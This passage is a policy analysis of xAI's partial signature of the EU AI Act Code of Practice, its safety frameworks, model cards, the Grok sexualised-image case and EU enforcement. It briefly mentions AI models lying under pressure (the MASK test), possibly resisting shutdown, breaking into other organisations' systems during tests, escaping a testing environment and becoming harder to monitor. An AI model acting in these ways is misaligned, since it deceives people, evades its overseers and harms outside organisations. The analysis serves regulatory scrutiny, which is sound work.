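To assess the risk of malicious use, xAI wrote a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of them. To assess the risk of loss of control, xAI uses MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. The model must be dishonest less than half the time.

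These limits are easy to check, but neither is the kind of tier the chapter requires. The limit on restricted questions measures how reliably the model refuses, whereas a tier has to measure what the model could do if a user got past its refusals. xAI listed tests of dangerous knowledge, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, but did not say what score would be too high.

The limit on dishonesty is weaker still. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which an AI pursues harmful aims of its own. This is slightly overstated, because the chapter lists deception as a possible source of loss of control. But a model could do well on MASK and still resist being shut down, and a limit that allows lying in almost half of cases would rule out very little.

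For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests, explaining that outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. Harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks, does not appear as a category.

The framework also had an escape clause. xAI thought it "conceivable" that the benefits of releasing a model could outweigh the risks that a test identified, for example if a model with dangerous cyber skills would help trusted defenders more than attackers. That kind of limited release is sensible in some cases, and the chapter itself mentions restricting access to vetted users. But the chapter requires a company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it goes ahead, however large the benefits.

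### The December version and the age of Grok 4.1

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both limits. xAI revised the document to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI and took over that law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The earlier version had put the number at more than 100 deaths. xAI also added periodic audits and a review of test results before each release.

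The AB 2013 data disclosure at the end of the document is the most useful part for judging xAI's EU duties. In it, xAI states that Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast began training in about September 2024, and Grok 4.1 in about May 2025. The shared date suggests that Grok 4 Fast came from the same run as Grok 4, in which case Grok 4 Fast's documentation and training summary are not due until August 2027.

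Grok 4.1's later date suggests a new training run. If so, xAI's duties for the model applied from its release in November 2025, xAI owed the AI Office a Model Report on it, and the summary of its training data, which nobody has found, is overdue. The date comes from xAI and is the best public evidence on this point, but it is not conclusive. xAI does not define when training "began", and the date could refer to further training of an older base.

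### The framework of June 2026

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, exactly two weeks before Grok 4.5 reached the EU market. Two weeks is the chapter's minimum, so xAI may well have planned the date around it.

The new version follows the chapter far more closely. xAI cites the Code, uses its vocabulary and names all four specified risks. It has removed the escape clause and now says it will release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. In other respects, xAI discloses less than before.

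| The chapter asks for | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The four specified risks | No category for manipulation | All four named; manipulation gets no section of its own |
| Measurable tiers | Two numerical limits, neither based on capability | Tiers mentioned but not defined; no numbers |
| Forecasts of reaching higher tiers | None | None |
| A security goal | Protection against a "motivated non-state actor" | A separate goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
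| Who is responsible | Risk owners, without job titles | Risk owners, without job titles |
| An explanation of changes | None | None |

The most important omission is the numbers. Anyone could have checked a future model card against the earlier limit of 1 in 20. xAI now says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but doesn't give any of them, so an outsider can't tell what result would stop a release.

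Much of the new text also repeats the Code without adding to it. The chapter lists example methods for gathering information, such as literature reviews, expert interviews and community consultations. xAI reproduces nearly the whole list without saying which methods it has used for Grok. Where xAI departs from the Code, its wording tends to be softer. Under the Code, a signatory whose model fails the assessment "will" withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary. xAI writes that it "may" limit features or repeat the assessment, and does not list withdrawing a model.

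Other companies also borrow the Code's language. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, refers to model-independent information, literature reviews and market analyses. But it also covers risk tiers, model reporting and managing changes to the framework, and xAI's public version contains little or nothing on these topics.

This does not prove that xAI has broken its commitments, because the tiers and forecasts could be in a version of the framework that xAI has not published. The AI Office is entitled to the full framework, but xAI only has to give the public a summary. However, xAI does not describe the public document as a summary. If it is the only version, it falls short of the chapter, because defining tiers is one of the central requirements.

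### The model cards

xAI's model cards are not Model Reports, which go to the AI Office, but they are the best public sign of what xAI tests. On its xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company says that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. Its punctuality has improved since the card for Grok 4, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), came out six weeks after the model.

The content has changed as well. The early cards are short and draw broad conclusions about safety. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that the company's measures "curtail a majority of the risk" and that the model's overall risk is low. The chapter calls for a much fuller argument that includes safety margins and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold.

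xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, comes closest to the chapter's list of risks. It has sections on CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and it treats loss of control separately.

The two cards from the summer are longer, but SpaceXAI says their main purpose is to show what the models are good at. Both include tests on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, jailbreaks, child safety, honesty and flattery. Neither has a section on harmful manipulation, although xAI had named it as one of its four main risks only weeks before. xAI may have tested for it privately, but it published such tests in April and then stopped.

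The cyber results show why published tiers would help. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5, with its safeguards switched off, scored 80.4% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. This puts Grok close to the strongest models available, less than a year after xAI justified its light safeguards by saying its models were weaker than human professionals.

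SpaceXAI responds that the released model refuses most clearly harmful cyber requests and that the skill is most useful to defenders. Both claims may be true. Testing without safeguards is good practice and close to what the chapter requires. But the 80.4% score can't be interpreted as a safety result until xAI says what score would call for stronger protection.

The cards also report how well Grok can do the work of SpaceXAI's own engineers, such as auditing training data and debugging the systems that train new models. SpaceXAI presents these results as a selling point under "R&D enablement", well away from the safety tests. The chapter, however, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, because it could help a model improve itself or its successors.

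In August, SpaceXAI corrected four results in the Grok 4.6 card, three of them from safety-related tests of hacking, self-harm and honesty. If the errors were large enough to undermine the company's case for releasing the model, it also had to update the Model Report.

### How xAI's framework compares with its rivals'

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including xAI (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. They published a score for every company on every criterion, with quotations and reasons.

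All the companies, including xAI, scored low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

In the findings, xAI got no credit for having an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic, G42, Cohere and Microsoft did. The chapter recommends such a role, held by somebody who does not also run research or products. No company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, so xAI's failure to set meaningful limits was typical of the industry.

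The study has three main limitations as evidence about xAI. It assesses companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. It also scores them against an ideal that is stricter than the Code in places, so a low score does not show a breach. Finally, it predates xAI's June 2026 framework, which would probably gain points for naming more risks and lose some for dropping its numerical limits. Stelling and colleagues warn about such revisions because, without a changelog, outsiders cannot tell a reasonable update from a weakened commitment.

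### The sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images, including images of real people who had not consented. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok in its mobile app, on its website and on X. On 22 January, its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", citing serious safety failures, poor age checks and failing content moderation. It noted that users could post Grok's output publicly on X, where it could go viral.

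The images are not among the four specified risks, so xAI did not automatically have to assess them as systemic. But when a signatory compiles its own list of risks, it must draw on examples that include "child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII)". xAI therefore had to consider the risk, although it could still have concluded that it was not systemic.

Its best argument for that conclusion is that the law defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also produce fake nude images. The images may also have come from a separate image generator that is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk, in which case the chapter would not apply to it.

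However, a model built into a large social network lets anyone create such an image in seconds and publish it there, and the chapter counts a model's reach and the speed of harm as signs of systemic risk. It also names these images as examples, which would be odd if they could never qualify. The chapter obliged xAI to examine the risk, but whether it obliged xAI to treat the risk as systemic is open to dispute.

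The duty to report incidents may reach further, because it is not limited to the four specified risks. It also covers serious harm to a person's mental health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model covered by the chapter led to such harm, xAI had 15 days from learning of the model's involvement to tell the AI Office. These reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI sent one.

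xAI knew about part of the problem. The card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, describes filters that reject requests for child sexual abuse material, and the Grok 4 Fast card lists such material among the things the model should refuse to help with. But neither the December framework nor the one from June 2026 mentions sexual images. In December, xAI still described Grok's public presence on X as a help in spotting and reducing risks, because the company could watch what happened there and respond quickly. The images spread on that same network.

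In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA fitted the case better because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and the Commission does not have to show that the harm is specific to the most advanced AI. Timing also mattered, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until August.

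The DSA case is also about a different issue, whether X, as a platform, managed the risks of offering Grok to its users. Neither outcome would establish whether xAI had complied with the Safety and Security chapter, including whether it had properly considered these images when it listed the risks of its models.

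## How the regulator and outside observers have treated the partial signature

The Commission has said very little in public about xAI's decision. Its clearest statement is below its list of signatories, where the European Commission writes that xAI will have to show compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". A copy of the page that the European Commission (2025) generated on 4 August 2025, soon after xAI signed, contains the same sentence. The Commission has updated the page since then, as two companies on the earlier list, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing, no longer appear. The unchanged sentence therefore suggests that xAI has not added a chapter.

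The Commission's wording is neutral and states the legal consequence of the partial signature, but not whether xAI has done what is required. Meta must use other means to show compliance with every duty, but the page has no such sentence about Meta because it does not list the company. The sentence is most likely meant to stop readers from assuming that xAI signed the whole Code.

The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where companies discuss how to apply the Code. It first met on 30 January 2026, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, names OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as members. Membership is optional for signatories, and most joined, according to Werner (2026) in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Neither article mentions xAI or lists every member. The full list is in the Taskforce's published rulebook, the Vademecum,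 which would show whether xAI takes part.

Taskforce membership could matter to xAI because the group also discusses a chapter that xAI refused to sign. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered what companies disclose about web crawling and opt-outs. Twelve days later, xAI first published its statements on piracy sites and on opt-outs across the web, in the summary for its voice model. xAI may have been responding to the discussion, but the start of enforcement on 2 August explains the timing just as well.

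### The powers in force since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and keeps its formal powers for cases that talks do not resolve. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice. The AI Office held them with providers throughout the first year. It does not publish what companies tell it, so xAI may have explained its alternative measures there without outsiders knowing.

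*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the AI Office's formal powers in the order the Office would normally use them. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not steps the Office has taken.

| Power | What the Commission can do | How it could apply to xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Ask for crawler logs, or for records of which training run produced Grok 4.1 |
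| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | Test what Grok 4.6 can do in cyberattacks without its safeguards |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Require xAI to complete its training-content summary |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish a breach, or a misleading answer to a request |

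The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise on the Act, warns it of a systemic risk. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure testing environments so that it need not rely on what companies report.

The AI Office's powers suit some duties better than others. For example, the Grok 4.5 summary lacks a list of crawled domains, and testing the model would not help because a model cannot reliably name the sites in its training data. The AI Office would have to raise the gap in talks, request the list, require xAI to publish it and, if xAI refused, propose a fine. For the risks in the chapter that xAI signed, an evaluation may be the most useful step, since most of the evidence available to outsiders is xAI's own test results.

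The Act also allows a kind of settlement, in which a provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding against it. He describes the option as covering only systemic risk, so xAI could use it for the subject of the chapter it signed but not to settle a dispute over its copyright policy.

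Sources disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring a request. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while a law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, puts it at 3% or €15 million. The Mondaq figures are correct, because Article 101 sets one ceiling for all these offences. The lower figures come from a different article, on AI systems. For xAI, a bigger uncertainty is whose turnover counts, since 3% of its own would presumably be far less than 3% of a total that included SpaceX, its owner.

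Some Grok models may not have to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI until August 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its WSGR Data Advisor, recommends that providers determine which of their models qualify for this extension and record their reasons. xAI would need such a record for Grok 4.1, since the training dates it has given suggest that the model does not qualify.

The AI Office also has to choose its cases. Christoph calls it "significantly underresourced" for its task and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office might therefore leave a partial signatory alone because other cases are more urgent, so months without visible action against xAI are poor evidence that it is satisfied.

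Under Article 89, companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office that its provider has broken the Act. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry. Complaints matter most for the information that xAI must give its business customers, because only those customers know what they have received.

### The first requests for information

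The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, probably sending its first requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's company represents non-European providers in the EU, so he is better placed to know when the letters arrived. The news probably became public on the weekend of 29 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports.

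Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered model safety and security, independent outside evaluation, and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It required them to provide the missing summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

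Sources differ on the number of recipients. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies. But according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Office had written to more than 30 companies "in two main areas". Mondaq may have mistaken the total for the copyright figure. Either way, the AI Office wrote to more companies than have signed the Code, so some recipients must be non-signatories.

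Regnier refused to name the recipients, saying that these were "simple requests for information" and that talks with all the companies were continuing. Although the requests carried a similar title, Mondaq calls them legally binding and warns that a provider that ignores one risks a fine. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen identified some recipients in an October interview, naming OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioning several Chinese companies.

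Nobody has publicly named xAI as a recipient of either set. It probably did not receive the copyright set, because by 24 August it had published summaries for Grok 4.5, its voice model and Grok 4.6, and so did not fit Mondaq's description of the recipients. The AI Office could still have decided that a summary without a list of domains was not detailed enough, but the recipients had also avoided informal talks, and there is no evidence that xAI did.

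It is less clear whether xAI received the safety questions. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. If all of them did, xAI was among them. But the known requests followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and none of the reports connects xAI with those incidents. xAI may have received questions, but it is equally possible that the AI Office began with the companies in the news.

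### What the requests reveal about a non-signatory's position

According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are covered, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If this account is accurate, the AI Office uses the chapters as a benchmark even for companies that refused them, and xAI would have to explain its copyright practice measure by measure, much as in a gap analysis.

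That standard would be stricter than the Act wherever the chapters go beyond it, and xAI could fairly object if the AI Office treated the lack of a complaints procedure for rightsholders as a breach. But the phrase is a lawyer's summary of what the requests imply, and the AI Office may apply the test more carefully than the summary suggests.

The copyright requests point to a more lenient approach. According to Mondaq, the AI Office chose the recipients based on whether they had published a summary or come to talks, not whether they had signed. A company in xAI's position could then avoid a formal request by publishing a summary and staying in contact. This would fit the AI Office's stated preference for dialogue, and it makes the three summaries xAI published that summer more useful to the company than their middling grades suggest.

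Companies that signed the whole Code have also faced formal questions. The AI Office wrote to two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, after it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects: the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

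Christoph had expected the AI Office to send non-signatories more requests, and thought a visible difference would encourage more companies to sign. No such difference is visible so far, at least among American companies, because the two that have faced the most public questioning accepted every chapter. The incidents explain that questioning better than the signatures do. Non-signatories may still be getting more questions in private, and the Chinese companies Virkkunen mentioned are not on the list of signatories.

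No ruling on any of the replies has been made public. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing them in October and notes that a request does not establish a breach. Until the AI Office publishes a decision on a company that has not signed a chapter, it will be unclear what counts as "adequate".

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. Much of the Safety and Security chapter, which xAI signed, concerns what a company does before release. If the Act turned out not to cover that stage, xAI's commitments there would depend more on its willingness to keep them.

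### The Commission's action over Grok on X

The Commission has acted most forcefully over Grok against X rather than xAI, and under a law other than the AI Act. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, as The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* reports. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. That same week, the Commission condemned the images of undressed women and children that people had made with Grok, calling them illegal.

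The Commission opened its formal investigation under the Digital Services Act later that month. Virkkunen told Euronews (2026) that the Commission wanted to know how X assessed and reduced risks now that Grok was "more and more integrated into X services". Fines under that law can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the limit for model providers under the AI Act. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its verification ticks and advertising practices.

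The signature could not have protected xAI in this case, since the Code relates only to the AI Act. The Commission was willing to act against a company owned by Elon Musk as soon as it had the power to do so, which is evidence against the idea that it has avoided xAI for political reasons.

### How observers have read the decision

Most early press coverage treated xAI as a signatory with doubts. The Decoder wrote that the company had "reluctantly" agreed to support the Code. The headline of Stieffatre's article described both xAI and Google as adhering to the Code with strong reservations. That matches the mood of both announcements, but grouping the companies obscures that Google signed the whole Code.

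Bertuzzi (2025) made a similar simplification in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, published by the regulatory news service MLex on 1 August 2025. Bertuzzi counted xAI among the developers that had signed, in contrast to Meta, and wrote that companies subscribing to the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. xAI can reasonably expect this only on systemic risk, so a reader who relied on the list would have thought xAI better protected on copyright than it is.

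xAI's own explanation was that it supports the part of the rules that promotes safety and objects to the rest. The Commission has in effect taken this at face value, since it accepted the signature for the one chapter and pointed out what remained. xAI's June 2026 framework gives the reading some support, because a company with no interest in the Safety and Security chapter might not have bothered to follow it more closely. The loss of the numerical limits weakens that support.

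A Dutch privacy inquiry found that chatbots gave voters distorted advice about elections, and its findings went to the Commission. In October, Bertuzzi (2025) argued in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the findings appeared to expose early violations of the Act's rules for general-purpose models. He thought they could lead to Commission scrutiny or lawsuits, and that the companies should treat them as a warning to prepare for August 2026.

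Bad voting advice from chatbots is a real risk, but it has little to do with the partial signature. OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole Code and were in the same position as xAI. It is also unclear which rule a provider would break if its chatbot gave such advice. The duties that apply to every provider concern documentation and copyright, so the best candidate is the duty to assess systemic risks, which applies only to providers of the most capable models.

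The timing helps xAI too, because the main Grok models available that October, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, probably qualify for the extension to August 2027. The case against xAI would be stronger for a newer model, but xAI could still rely on the Code for systemic risk because it signed that chapter. Not having signed the Transparency chapter would hurt xAI only if the inquiry moved on to its documentation.

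In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, named OpenAI, Google and xAI as leading developers that had failed to publish a summary of their training data. The law requires this summary whether or not a developer signs the Code. They argued that well-funded companies had no excuse, because small open-source teams had managed it. Four of the five summaries they examined earned a passing grade.

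The comparison is fair as a point about effort, but the legal accusation against xAI was less certain in March because some Grok models have until August 2027 to comply. xAI has since published summaries for its flagship models, but the legal question remains open for Grok 4.1.

Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who helped draft the Code as part of the working group, told TechInformed that the text was a consensus reached "under real time pressure" and a "best effort starting point" that would need to evolve. He was not commenting on xAI's objections in particular, but if the drafters themselves expected to revise the Code, a company could reasonably dislike parts of it without opposing regulation as such. Cleghorn also thought the text established basic norms, which favours signing.

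Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the AI researcher Stuart Russell and three organisations in an open letter to EU leaders. They want the Commission to enforce both the Act and the Code fully, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. In Uuk's account they do not single out xAI, but their demand would mean holding it to the safety chapter and testing its other measures against the Act.

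They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. xAI's position depends on several such declarations, including when it began training each model, what its crawler does when a site refuses it, and how Grok performed in safety tests. The AI Office can demand the records behind all of them, but it needs people and equipment to check whether the records are accurate.

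Rightsholders think even the Copyright chapter requires too little, and they have objected more to the rules than to xAI. In xAI's case, they need to know whether its crawler complies with opt-outs, which the AI Office is better placed to find out.
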